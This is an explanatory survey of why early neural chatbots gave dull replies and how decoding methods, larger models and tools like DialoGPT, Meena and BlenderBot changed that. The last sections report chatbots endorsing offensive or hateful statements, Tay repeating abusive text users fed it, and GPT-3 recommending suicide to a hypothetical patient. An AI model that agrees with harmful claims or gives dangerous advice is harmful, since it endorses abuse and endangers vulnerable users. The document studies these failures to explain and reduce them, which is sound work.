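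A chatbot can give dull replies even if its model's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose that after a certain message, "I don't know" has a probability of 0.04, and 960 specific replies have a probability of 0.001 each. Together the specific replies have a probability of 0.96, so most people would give one of them. But "I don't know" is 40 times as likely as any particular one, so a program that searches for the single most likely reply will always choose it.

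The question about the model's name works similarly. The possible names split the probability of a proper answer among them, while "I don't know" is a single reply. It is also short, which helps because a reply's probability usually shrinks with every token. Cao and Clark note that more thorough searches for the most likely reply often produce very short ones.

The problem is worse when a model distinguishes poorly between messages. Suppose it can't tell the message in the example from nine others, each with its own 960 specific replies. It then spreads the probability of 0.96 over 9,600 replies, giving each 0.0001. "I don't know" suits all ten messages, so it keeps its probability of 0.04 and is 400 times as likely as any specific reply.

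### Penalizing common replies

Li and colleagues proposed comparing how likely a reply is after the message with how likely it is in general. If *S* is the message and *T* is a possible reply, the program chooses the reply with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(T) = \log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

The weight λ controls how heavily the score penalizes common replies. When λ is 1, the score is the logarithm of *p(T|S)*/*p(T)*, the factor by which the message *S* raises the probability of the reply *T*. The average of this score over all messages and replies is the mutual information between them, so Li and colleagues called their method maximum mutual information.

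In the example, suppose that the probability of "I don't know" is 0.03 in general and that of each specific reply is 0.00001. The message raises the probability of "I don't know" to 0.04, a factor of 1.3, so that reply scores 0.42 bits. The message makes each specific reply 100 times as likely, so each scores 6.64 bits. The program now chooses a specific reply, and with these numbers any weight between about 0.46 and 1 would give the same result.

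The method can also favour nonsense, because nonsense is rare in general. For example, a garbled reply might have a probability of one in a billion after this message and one in a trillion otherwise.

| Reply | *p(T\|S)* | *p(T)* | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.04 | 0.03 | **−4.64** | −2.11 | 0.42 |
| A specific reply | 0.001 | 0.00001 | −9.97 | **−1.66** | 6.64 |
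| A garbled reply | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | −29.90 | −9.97 | **9.97** |

A weight of 1 now selects the garbled reply, but a weight of 0.5 still selects a specific reply. Li and colleagues got ungrammatical replies in practice, so they penalized only the first few words, which largely determine how a reply continues.

In a second version, they had the ordinary model list its most likely replies, then reordered the list with the help of another model that predicted the message from the reply. "I don't know" is poor evidence of what the other person said, so it drops down the list. By Bayes' theorem, the two versions' scores are mathematically equivalent, but they give different results in practice. Ritter and colleagues' program had also used probabilities in both directions, but the first sequence-to-sequence chatbots dropped this approach.

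On film dialogue, the first version more than tripled the ratio of different words to total words. Judges compared the second version's replies to 1,000 Twitter messages with the ordinary model's, and preferred the second version's by a modest margin. Li and colleagues had told them to favour specific replies over generic ones, so they might not have preferred the new replies otherwise. Greater variety also didn't guarantee better replies. Ritter and colleagues' program used a greater variety of words than either model, but lost to the second version by a wider margin than the ordinary model did.

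Specific replies could also be irrelevant. The ordinary model answered "I'm losing my grip" with "I don't know what you are talking about", while the new score selected "I'm the only one in the world".

### Hidden variables, extra replies and filtered data

Other researchers changed the model or its training data. Cao and Clark added a latent variable, a list of 64 numbers that the model draws at random before each reply. It searches for the most likely reply given the message and the numbers. This resembles drawing a speaker state and then a reply, except that the model learns in training how to use the numbers. During training, a second network takes the recorded reply and estimates which numbers would have helped produce it. The model tends to ignore the numbers if it can predict the reply without them, so Cao and Clark hid some of the reply's words from the decoder to make the numbers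 more useful.

Of the new model's replies to 200 prompts, 76% were distinct, compared with 35% for an ordinary model. Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, object that the variety comes from the random numbers and that the underlying model is no better than before. One of Cao and Clark's own tests supports them. With every random number set to zero, the model always gave the same reply to a given prompt, and only about 35% of its replies were distinct, as with the ordinary model.

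Another approach was to give the model several ways to get from a message to a reply. Jiang and de Rijke describe a model by Tao and colleagues that gave more varied replies by using several "attention heads", each of which can focus on a different aspect of the message. *Multi-Referenced Training for Dialogue Response Generation* (Zhao and Kawahara, 2020) combined up to 100 latent variables in one model. In a version with 20 variables, each tested separately, one tended to produce generic, safe replies and another more varied wording. When the model combined the variables, the generic one had an average weight of 0.39 and the varied one 0.08.

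Zhao and Kawahara also changed the training data. Models trained on DailyDialog usually learn from one recorded reply to each remark, as if no other reply were right. Zhao and Kawahara had GPT-2, a stronger language model from 2019, write 100 replies to each conversation, and trained older kinds of model on those replies instead of the human ones. Judges rated 68.5% of one older model's replies as sensible and 67% as specific, up from 59.5% and 60%. The model with 20 latent variables improved more, from 52.5% to 72.5% sensible and from 63.5% to 74% specific.

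Some of this improvement came from imitating a better model. Replacing each human reply with a single GPT-2 reply gave the first model about 40% of its total gain on an automatic quality score.

Csaky and colleagues removed training data instead of adding it. For each reply, they computed the entropy of the remarks that came before it, which is high for a reply like "I don't know" that follows many different remarks. They removed every remark and reply pair whose reply had more than 1 bit of entropy, about 7% of DailyDialog, and trained a model on the rest. Its replies averaged 10.9 words, compared with 8.6 for a model trained on everything, and it did better on 16 of 17 automatic measures. But they didn't ask people to judge the replies, and the automatic measures were unreliable. On Twitter data, replies picked at random from the training set did better on some of these measures than the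 trained models did.

### Did the models learn an average?

A common explanation for dull replies, given by Csaky and colleagues, is that a model trained on many replies to the same remark has to learn some average of them. This would make sense for a model that outputs a single number. If half the recorded answers to a question are 0 and half are 10, a model trained to minimize its squared error will answer 5, which nobody said. But a language model can give 0 and 10 a probability of ½ each, and its training rewards it most for doing so. "I don't know" is also a separate reply that people sometimes give, not an average of "having lunch" and "sleeping".

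The experiments don't fit the averaging explanation well either. If seeing many replies to one remark made models dull, training on 100 replies per conversation should have made Zhao and Kawahara's models duller. Instead, judges found the models' replies more specific, although the first model used slightly fewer different word pairs. Removing remarks that get many different replies should also have improved Csaky and colleagues' models more than removing generic replies, but it improved them less. This result is weaker evidence because the filter misses open-ended questions that have only one recorded reply.

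Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, tested whether having many possible outputs makes a model's output dull. They trained the same kind of sequence-to-sequence model on film dialogue and on translation from English to German. They then shuffled part of the translation data, pairing some English sentences with random German ones. The table gives the output's length as a percentage of human length and its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human version on a scale from 0 to 100.

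| Training data | Length | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue | 81.3% | 1.84 |
| Translation | 98.9% | 27.2 |
| Translation, 25% shuffled | 97.9% | 24.4 |
| Translation, 50% shuffled | 96.6% | 21.1 |
| Translation, 75% shuffled | 92.6% | 17.2 |
| Translation, all shuffled | 74.0% | 0.02 |

Shuffling made the output shorter and reduced the variety of its words, as in dialogue. Wei and colleagues conclude only that having many possible outputs could be one cause of dull replies. Their imitation of dialogue is imperfect, since the many replies to a remark usually relate to it, while a random German sentence is unrelated to the English one. The dialogue model also learned from far fewer examples, 221,000 compared with 5.8 million.

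The effect was small until all the data was shuffled. With 75% shuffled, the model still produced recognizable translations of nearly normal length. This is probably because the random sentences were different each time, so a correct translation was still the most likely single output. With everything shuffled, no specific sentence was much more likely than the others, and the model used a small set of common words. Conversation, too, often has no single reply that is much more likely than the rest.

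### Search, weak models and overconfidence

If searching for the most likely reply causes dullness, a search that is worse at finding it should give better replies, and in two studies it did. The simplest search takes the most likely token at each step, which can miss the most likely whole reply. Li and colleagues found that this search gave more varied replies and a slightly higher BLEU score than one that kept the 200 best partial replies at each step. Csaky and colleagues also got better results from the simple search on every measure they used.

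Cao and Clark's comparison is more direct, because they used one trained model, with the same probabilities each time, and changed only how the program chose a reply. Searching for the most likely reply gave 35% distinct replies, a version of Li and colleagues' score gave 62%, and sampling, which draws words at random but favors likely ones, gave 78%.

Sampling wasn't a satisfactory solution at the time because the models were too weak. If a model's probabilities matched people's, replies sampled from it would be as sensible as human replies. When Cao and Clark drew words in proportion to their model's probabilities, the replies included "because i'm hotel". They then adjusted the probabilities to favour likely words more strongly, but judges still accepted only about 1.2 of every 5 replies. Searching for the most likely reply had partly hidden the model's errors because it kept to safe phrases.

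Jiang and de Rijke suspected that models' overconfidence also contributed to dull replies. They found that as a model wrote generic replies to one message, the probability of its most likely next word tended to rise with each word. One of the replies eventually repeated itself. They suggested penalizing confident predictions during training, but didn't test whether this would help.

Their evidence is thin, since growing confidence isn't necessarily a mistake. After "I don't", the word "know" really is very likely. Csaky and colleagues' results also point the other way. They kept training a model long after its predictions on new conversations had begun to get worse. This usually makes a model overconfident, but its replies became longer and more varied. Some of this may have been memorization, because the same remarks can occur in both the training and test conversations.

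The remaining possible cause is the training objective. Li and colleagues blamed it for generic replies, but they trained their models in the usual way and changed only how the program chose a reply, so their results are evidence against searching for the most likely reply rather than against next-token training. Vinyals and Le's complaint is harder to answer, because a model could predict replies perfectly and still have no aim in the conversation. But the lack of an aim doesn't explain why a third of a chatbot's replies are stock phrases. Most of these seem to come from searching for the most likely reply, and weak models made the problem worse.

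### How the problem faded

Li and colleagues had considered sampling but rejected it because they thought researchers should find a proper objective and optimize it exactly, rather than add noise to a bad one. But chatbots improved mainly through stronger models and better sampling methods.

Zhao and Kawahara trained GPT-2 on DailyDialog with the ordinary objective and only the recorded replies. In the test, it produced 23,438 different word pairs, compared with 7,369 for an older sequence-to-sequence model trained on the same conversations. On a five-point automatic rating of how appropriate the replies were, GPT-2 scored 4.28 and the older model scored 3.42. GPT-2 had already learned from a large amount of web text, so it needed no special score or filter to produce replies more specific than "I don't know".

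## Better sampling and larger models, 2018 to 2021

Between 2018 and 2021, the largest chatbots grew to billions of parameters. Many developers also switched from having programs search for the most likely reply to having them draw one at random, with rules to exclude unlikely tokens. The choice of rule made a large difference to the models of that time. It matters less for current assistant models, whose further training has already concentrated the probability on fewer continuations.

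### Why plain sampling fails

Plain sampling, which draws tokens with the model's own probabilities, avoids the stock phrases that a search finds, but it sometimes picks a token that makes no sense. If 1% of the probability at each step lies on bad tokens, the chance that a text of *n* tokens contains at least one is:

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If each token has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad token is about 18% in a reply of 20 tokens and 63% in a text of 100. A bad token can also make later ones worse, because it becomes part of their context. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) had GPT-2 continue a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With plain sampling, the unicorns became Bolivian cattle that say "Lunch, marge." The paper blames the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a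 low probability but together come up too often.

Training does little to remove this tail. Suppose a model predicts human text perfectly, except that it lowers every correct probability by 1% and spreads the difference over nonsense. Its average loss on real text rises by only log₂(1/0.99), about 0.014 bits per token, so its perplexity is only 1% worse. But about 63% of 100-token texts sampled from it would contain nonsense. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) make the same point in general terms in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*: next-token training pushes a model to give good text a high probability, but doesn't require all high-probability text to be good.

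### Ways to leave out unlikely tokens

Suppose the next word could be a safe word with a probability of 0.30, one of ten more specific words with a probability of 0.069 each, or one of a hundred bad words with a probability of 0.0001 each. Together, the bad words have a probability of 0.01.

One remedy is to change the temperature, *t*. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*t* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

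$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/t}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/t}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature below 1 shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and as it approaches 0 the program almost always picks the most likely token.

Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, so the set is larger when more tokens are plausible.

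In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) started from the idea that people avoid words that carry much more or much less information than expected at that point. Their program computes the entropy of the next token and ranks all tokens by how close their surprise is to it. It then keeps tokens from the top of the ranking until their total probability reaches a threshold. In the example, the entropy is 3.3 bits, and the surprise is 3.9 bits for each specific word, 1.7 for the safe word and 13.3 for each bad word. The specific words therefore rank first, and a low threshold leaves out the safe word, which is the most likely.

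| Method | Safe word | Specific words, total | Bad words, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 30% | 69% | 1% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 65.4% | 34.6% | under 0.001% |
| Top-k, *k* = 5 | 52.1% | 47.9% | 0 |
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 30.2% | 69.5% | 0.3% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.95 | 30.3% | 69.7% | 0 |
| Locally typical, threshold 0.65 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Lowering the temperature nearly eliminates the bad words, but it more than doubles the safe word's share, which brings back some of the old dullness. With top-k sampling, a *k* of 5 excludes six of the ten specific words, and a *k* of 40 includes 29 bad ones. No single *k* suits every context. After "The square root of 4 is", a *k* of 40 allows 39 tokens besides the most likely one. If the model gives "2" a probability of 0.99, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 allows only that token.

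These cutoffs began as rules of thumb. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding every token below some probability can guarantee that each token the program draws had a nonzero chance of coming next. The guarantee is modest, since even a token that people use once in a million times would satisfy it.

### How the methods compared

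Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, producing 5,000 passages with each method. They measured the perplexity of each text according to GPT-2, and how often a passage ended by repeating a phrase at least three times. They also trained a classifier to tell human from generated text, using GPT-2's probabilities and people's judgments of how typical the text was. A higher score in the last column means the classifier had more trouble telling them apart.

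| Method | Perplexity | Ended in a loop | Similarity to human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | |
| Likeliest token at each step | 1.50 | 73.66% | |
| Search keeping 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% | |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, *k* = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, *k* = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

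Searching for likely text produced loops because each repetition of a phrase made another repetition more probable. Plain sampling had the opposite problem, producing text with a much higher perplexity than human text. Nucleus sampling scored best, but only slightly better than top-k sampling with a large *k*. The scores for these two methods are approximate because both give most tokens a probability of zero, which the test can't handle, so Holtzman and colleagues mixed in some of the full distribution.

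Later differences between sampling methods were even smaller. Meister and colleagues asked people to rate stories from a version of GPT-2 trained on story writing. Average ratings for all the methods fell between 4.09 and 4.15, and human stories got 4.12. Locally typical sampling had the highest rating, by a margin about the size of the measurement error. None of these tests used conversations, where replies are shorter and plain sampling has fewer chances to go wrong.

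### Quality rises with likelihood, then falls

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues tested how a text's probability relates to its quality. GPT-2 was given the first 20 words of news articles and wrote the next 30 tokens, and 146 people rated 100 of these continuations, which had very different probabilities. The least likely ones were nonsense. Ratings improved with probability up to a log-probability of about −58, then got worse. If the logarithms are natural, the peak corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. The most likely continuations tended to repeat themselves. One, about the Atlanta Falcons football team, finished its sentence and then copied the opening of the article.

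Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues call this the likelihood trap. Searching for the likeliest text leads directly to it. Plain sampling rarely does, since fewer than 0.5% of the sampled texts were likelier than the peak.

The most likely text can be unusual even when the model's probabilities are right, just as "I don't know" was unusual among the 960 specific replies. Meister and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which would be very surprising to see. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely, but there are so many of them that their combined probability is about 8%.

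Holtzman and colleagues also suggest that people don't write the most likely text because they avoid stating the obvious. They doubted that larger models with the usual training would solve the problem. People probably do avoid the obvious, but the gap between human text and the most likely text isn't evidence for this explanation, because the coin's typical sequences are also far from the most likely one without any such avoidance. The coin example, however, doesn't explain why the most likely text is a loop that people would almost never write.

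As a simple fix, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues favoured likely texts but discarded those beyond the peak. This did worse than temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling. One problem was that they used the same cutoff throughout, though the peak probably varies between prompts. Another was that texts with the same total probability can differ in quality. People preferred texts sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to equally likely plain samples. This makes sense if some plain samples contained one absurd token among very predictable ones, because such a text can have the same total probability as one in which every token is reasonable.

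### When the likeliest output is good enough

Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, compared translation with grammar correction, using the same kind of model for both. They measured how open each task is by counting the edits needed to turn one person's answer into another's, relative to the length of the answers. Translation was much more open.

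A search that keeps more partial outputs at each step is better at finding likely outputs. Translations were best when the search kept 4 and got much worse when it kept many more. Corrections stopped improving when it kept about 10, but didn't get worse after that. The most likely correction had 40% of the probability on average, so the model would often have produced it anyway. For almost all translations, even the 1,000 best outputs the search found had less than half of the probability between them.

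Human replies vary more than human translations do, so the likeliest reply is presumably an even poorer choice, though Stahlberg and colleagues didn't test conversation. Their results also suggest exceptions, because they found the same pattern among individual sentences, with probability more concentrated where people's answers agreed. When someone says they have to take a business call, nearly everyone tells them to go ahead, so the likeliest reply is probably fine.

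### Evenly and unevenly surprising replies

Some linguists think people spread information evenly over a sentence, so that no word is much more surprising than the others. In *How do decoding algorithms distribute information in dialogue responses?*, Venkatraman, He and Reitter (2023) tested whether this makes replies better. They took a version of GPT-2 trained on Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations between people playing assigned characters, and had it reply to 7,500 conversations using different sampling methods. They then calculated how much the surprise varied from token to token in each reply.

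Human replies were less even than the model's under every method. Always choosing the most likely token produced the most even replies, and looser cutoffs made the model's replies more like human ones. The test's design partly explains this, because a cutoff removes the surprising tokens that would make a reply uneven. People also choose some words that GPT-2 predicts badly.

Raters judged whether replies were related to the conversation, kept it going and were interesting. Overall, evenness did not correlate with these ratings. When Venkatraman and colleagues grouped replies by average surprise, raters preferred less even replies in some of the groups with very low or very high surprise. They suggest that uneven replies could help avoid the likelihood trap. The evidence is weak because some groups contained very few replies, and about two of the 36 correlations they calculated would look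 significant by chance.

The result suggests that making every word of a reply equally informative is a poor goal. It doesn't refute Meister and colleagues' idea, which allows surprise to rise and fall with the entropy at each point. In "We drove to the coast", the word "coast" can be much more surprising than "the" and still be about as surprising as expected.

### DialoGPT

Larger models made sampling more useful because they put less probability on bad tokens. *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) trained GPT-2 further on 147 million Reddit exchanges, with the ordinary next-token objective. It left out the blandest replies, about 1% of the data, which consisted almost entirely of very common three-word sequences.

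One version of DialoGPT generated 16 replies with top-k sampling, then used Li and colleagues' method to choose the one from which a second model could best predict the previous message. Judges strongly preferred DialoGPT to an older sequence-to-sequence chatbot, and seemed to prefer this version's replies to human ones. Zhang, Sun and colleagues think this is because many of the human replies were erratic or referred to internet jokes that the judges didn't know. DialoGPT's apparent win over humans may therefore be due more to the flaws of the Reddit replies it was compared with than to the quality of its own.

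Search also produced more varied replies than its reputation suggests. When the program took the likeliest token at each step, 26% of the word pairs in its replies were distinct. A search that kept ten partial replies raised this to 49%, slightly more than the 46% for sampling with the second model. The figure for human replies was 63%. Filtering out bland replies may have helped by leaving the search fewer stock phrases to find.

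### Meena

Google's Meena was much larger, with 2.6 billion parameters. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations (*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, 2020). Each training example was a reply and up to seven turns before it, and the only objective was to predict the reply's next token.

"Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot" evaluated the chatbot Meena by asking people whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it would fit dozens of other remarks. A reply that mentions Roger Federer is also specific. The sensibleness and specificity average is the mean of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

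Specificity matters because a generic reply can make sense in many conversations. Adiwardana and colleagues built a simple bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". On a fixed set of conversations, 70% of its replies made sense, compared with 62% of DialoGPT's. But none of its replies were specific, so its overall score was 35%, below DialoGPT's 51%.

In free conversation, people talking to one another scored 86%, with 97% of their turns sensible and 75% specific. The basic version of Meena scored 72% and an improved version 79%. The older chatbots Cleverbot and Mitsuku each scored 56%, and DialoGPT scored 48%, although Adiwardana and colleagues had to write their own decoding program for it.

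Meena sampled 20 replies at a temperature of 0.88 and gave the most likely one. When Meena was asked why it liked the ocean, a search for the most likely reply produced "Why don't you like the ocean?" and many versions of "I don't like the ocean, I love it." Randomly sampled replies mentioned snorkelling, waves and the smell of the sea.

Choosing from 20 replies instead of drawing one raised the score by about 10 points, but choosing from 400 made the replies less sensible than choosing from 20. This fits the rise and fall that Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues found. The most probable of 20 draws is rarely nonsense, while the most probable of 400 is closer to what a search would find.

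The improved version of Meena gained 2 points from top-k sampling and another 5 from a rule that removed replies repeating an earlier turn. About a third of the basic version's conversations contained such repetition, usually towards the end. In one, Meena kept replying that it would love to go to Japan, even after the other person accused it of lying.

### What the Meena correlation showed

Adiwardana and colleagues trained many versions of Meena that differed in size, design and length of training. Versions that were better at predicting people's replies also gave more sensible and specific replies of their own. In free conversation, differences in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, accounted for 93% of the variation in scores for sensibleness and specificity. Adiwardana and colleagues thought that better prediction alone might be enough to reach a human-level score, though they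 said it was unclear whether the trend would continue.

This was good evidence against the suspicion that next-token training was the wrong objective for chatbots. It also partly answered Holtzman and colleagues' doubt about larger models, since Meena became more specific without a change to the training objective. But all these versions learned from the same conversations and used the same decoding method, so the correlation doesn't show that perplexity could rank chatbots trained on different data. It also doesn't account for changes in decoding, which raised one model's score from 72% to 79% without changing its predictions.

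A high score doesn't make a reply acceptable, either. When told "You must have read a lot of books", Meena answered "Reading's for nerds", which raters judged both sensible and specific. Another reply, about the ocean, said that Meena had moved to Hawaii and was going to college for marine biology, which could be true of a student but not of a chatbot. A model that predicted social media perfectly would reply just as people do there, including being rude and telling life stories. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledged that their score didn't cover qualities such as empathy.

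### BlenderBot

Facebook's BlenderBot, released three months after Meena, relied less on prediction alone. According to *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022), it had up to 9.4 billion parameters and learned from 1.5 billion examples of public conversation. Its developers then trained it on conversations chosen to teach skills such as showing empathy, keeping to a personality and using knowledge from Wikipedia.

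The developers also went back to searching for likely replies, with restrictions. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), their own account, describes two ways to keep search from producing very short replies. One was to forbid the token that ends a reply until the reply reached a minimum length. The other was to predict, based on human conversations, whether the next turn would be under 10, 20 or 30 tokens, or longer, and to set the minimum accordingly. The program could also block any three-word sequence that had already appeared.

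With a minimum length of 20 tokens, the program can't reply with only "I don't know", so it has to search for the likeliest reply among longer ones, which can contain more information. Earlier researchers had found search inferior to sampling, but *Affective social anthropomorphic intelligent system* (2023) reports that BlenderBot's developers could control how dull the replies were by adjusting the minimum length.

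People who compared pairs of conversations found BlenderBot more engaging and more human than the best earlier chatbot, which *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (2022) attributes to the training on skills. Size probably mattered less, since a version with 2.7 billion parameters, about as many as Meena, performed almost as well as the largest one. But the extra training and the length rules didn't solve all of BlenderBot's problems. *There is no rose without a thorn* (2022) reports that it repeated what the user had just said, forgot earlier parts of the conversation and gave false information.

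## Probable replies that people reject

People say many things to one another that they wouldn't accept from a chatbot. Next-token training rewards a model for matching how often people give a reply, but the person who receives the reply cares whether it is acceptable from this speaker in this situation. Between 2016 and 2022, several chatbots upset or endangered people with replies that many internet users could have written.

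### Frequency and acceptability

Suppose that 60% of a forum's replies to a certain kind of insult endorse it and 40% object. Without more context, the best possible model of the forum gives endorsement a probability of 0.6, and its average surprisal over which kind of reply comes next is 0.97 bits. A chatbot that samples from this model endorses the insult 60% of the time. A model that endorsed the insult only 5% of the time would make a more acceptable chatbot but predict the forum much worse, with an average surprisal of 2.62 bits. Reducing prediction error therefore moves the chatbot's endorsement rate toward 60%, whether it started higher or lower, rather than toward zero.

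Favouring likely replies makes things worse. If the program chooses between endorsing and objecting as it would between two tokens, a temperature of 0.5 raises the share of endorsements to 69%, and always choosing the more likely option raises it to 100%.

The 60% also doesn't measure what people think, because most readers never reply and the training text includes only the replies. Suppose 1,000 people read the insult and 900 disapprove. If 30 of the 100 who approve write a reply, and only 20 of the 900 who disapprove do, then 60% of the 50 replies endorse an insult that 90% of readers reject.

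Acceptability also depends on who is speaking. A joke that works between old friends can be offensive coming from a doctor. A model trained on a forum learns to reply like any of its users, including the trolls, but a person using a chatbot is talking to what seems to be a single speaker.

### Tay

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours because it was posting obscene and inflammatory messages, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recount in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Some of the offensive tweets were copies of sentences that users had told Tay to repeat, so they are not evidence that it learned abuse from its users, as people often say it did.

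Microsoft's chatbot Tay could tweet an offensive sentence copied from a user without having learned anything. Such a tweet shows that its developers had not blocked an obvious kind of misuse. An offensive reply to an ordinary message would be better evidence that the model had come to treat such replies as likely. It is unclear how many of Tay's tweets were of each kind, so the episode is weak evidence about prediction itself. Readers had reason to reject both kinds, since both came from Microsoft's chatbot. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of Tay which concluded that designers must expect users to attack a chatbot and plan for it.

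### Agreeing with offensive comments

*Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence about what models learn from ordinary online conversation. It used 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019, half chosen at random and half chosen because a classifier rated the last comment as offensive. DialoGPT and GPT-3 each added a reply to every thread. GPT-3's prompt described the text as a conversation between several people on Reddit, so its task was to continue as a Reddit user would.

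Five crowdworkers judged whether each comment was offensive and whether it agreed with the comments before it. Reddit users agreed with earlier offensive comments 42% of the time, but with safe ones only 13% of the time. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were both almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

Baheti and colleagues suspect that Reddit users mostly avoid replying to offensive comments unless they agree with them. If so, Reddit resembles the invented forum, where the replies misrepresented the readers. An automatic analysis of 5 million threads also found that users were about three times as likely to agree with offensive comments. It couldn't test the explanation, because it had no data on people who read a comment and didn't reply.

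The exact percentages are uncertain. The crowdworkers often disagreed about whether one comment agreed with another. Their consistency was 0.22 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. They also found about a quarter of DialoGPT's replies implausible, which makes agreement harder to judge.

Removing offensive language from the training data only partly solved the problem. DialoGPT's developers had left out threads with offensive phrases. Only 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 40% of GPT-3's and 66% of Reddit users', but the crowdworkers still judged 179 of its 2,000 replies offensive.

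Two annotators also judged replies to 250 offensive threads. The last row of the table shows DialoGPT after further training on replies that classifiers rated as inoffensive and as neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the previous comment.

| Chatbot | Plausible | Agreed with the comment | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 65.2% | 21.2% | 26.0% |
| BlenderBot | 91.2% | 26.0% | 13.6% |
| DialoGPT, further trained | 77.2% | 17.2% | 18.4% |

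BlenderBot was the least offensive of the chatbots but agreed with offensive comments the most. Its developers had trained it on polite conversations between crowdworkers, which may have taught it to agree. It often answered an offensive comment with a friendly opening such as "I know right?", which looks harmless by itself but endorses the comment. When Baheti and colleagues trained DialoGPT further on inoffensive replies without excluding those that agreed, its agreement with offensive comments rose from 13.8% to 18.4%, as measured by an automatic classifier. When they also excluded replies that agreed, the rate fell to 9%.

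### Three ways to cause harm

Dinan and colleagues named three ways in which chatbots fail:

- **Instigator effect.** The chatbot produces harmful content itself, as Tay did. What counts as harmful can depend on the audience. One chatbot read out a news item saying that Santa Claus was "definitely dead", which is a problem only if children are listening.
- **Yea-sayer effect.** The chatbot agrees with a harmful statement or otherwise responds badly to it. When a tester told Microsoft's chatbot Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied "Heck women:(". Dinan and colleagues also call this the ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot that used pattern matching to turn people's own words into replies.
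- **Impostor effect.** The chatbot gives unsafe advice on a matter that calls for an expert, such as a medical emergency.

A chatbot can cause the last kind of harm without giving any advice. In one of their examples, a man told Siri that he was taking the painkiller OxyContin and asked how many drinks he could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the man concluded that he could drink until then, a mistake that could have killed him. People expect a reply to a question to answer it, so he took the irrelevant reply as an answer.

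In 2020, testers tried GPT-3 as a medical chatbot. Baheti and colleagues report that it recommended suicide to a hypothetical patient. The reply agreed with a harmful idea and appeared to carry the authority of a medical adviser.

One such reply doesn't show how often GPT-3 would have given it, but even a low rate would be unacceptable. If a medical chatbot endorsed suicide in one of every 1,000 conversations with suicidal patients, it would do so about 50 times in 50,000 such conversations. As with the nonsense that plain sampling sometimes produces, next-token training does little to prevent these errors, because rare errors barely raise a model's average surprise, however much harm they do.

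Developers can reduce the instigator effect by choosing better training data. Agreement and bad advice are harder to prevent, according to Dinan and colleagues, because the system has to recognize that the situation is dangerous. They suggest using a classifier to detect such situations and then giving a reply that experts wrote in advance, such as the phone number for emergency services. Baheti and colleagues point out that shutting down a conversation whenever a classifier detects offence would also end some inoffensive conversations, because the classifiers of the time often raised false alarms.

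### Judging "I agree with you"

"I agree with you" is a fine reply to someone who says they need a holiday, but a hateful one to someone who says that immigrants are vermin. Because the reply is identical in both cases, a filter that checks only the chatbot's reply has to accept both or reject both.

Even when offence is visible in the reply itself, word lists miss most of it. Dinan and colleagues tried a list of offensive words on 500 utterances that people had labelled as safe or unsafe. The list flagged almost no safe utterances, but it found only 7% of the unsafe ones. A classifier trained on conversations found 49%.

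To test whether chatbots would agree with offensive statements, they made 510 of them by combining social groups with negative adjectives, and gave them to several chatbots. More than half of DialoGPT's replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and went on to agree. People on Reddit often use this phrase to support an unpopular comment, but nobody had voted in the test, so it was out of place as well as offensive.

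The automatic measures gave contradictory results for these replies. A program that looked for negation treated nearly all of DialoGPT's replies as disagreement because of the word "don't". A program that measured sentiment found 76% of them positive, which the test counted as agreement. A classifier that read each reply together with the statement before it rated 72% as offensive.

Small changes in wording also changed the replies. BlenderBot agreed when told that women are "usually" foolish, but mildly disagreed when the statement began with "I think" instead. A person's opinion of the statement would hardly depend on which wording was used. A model that predicts replies can respond differently if the two wordings tend to get different replies in its training data, though Dinan and colleagues didn't test whether this was the cause.

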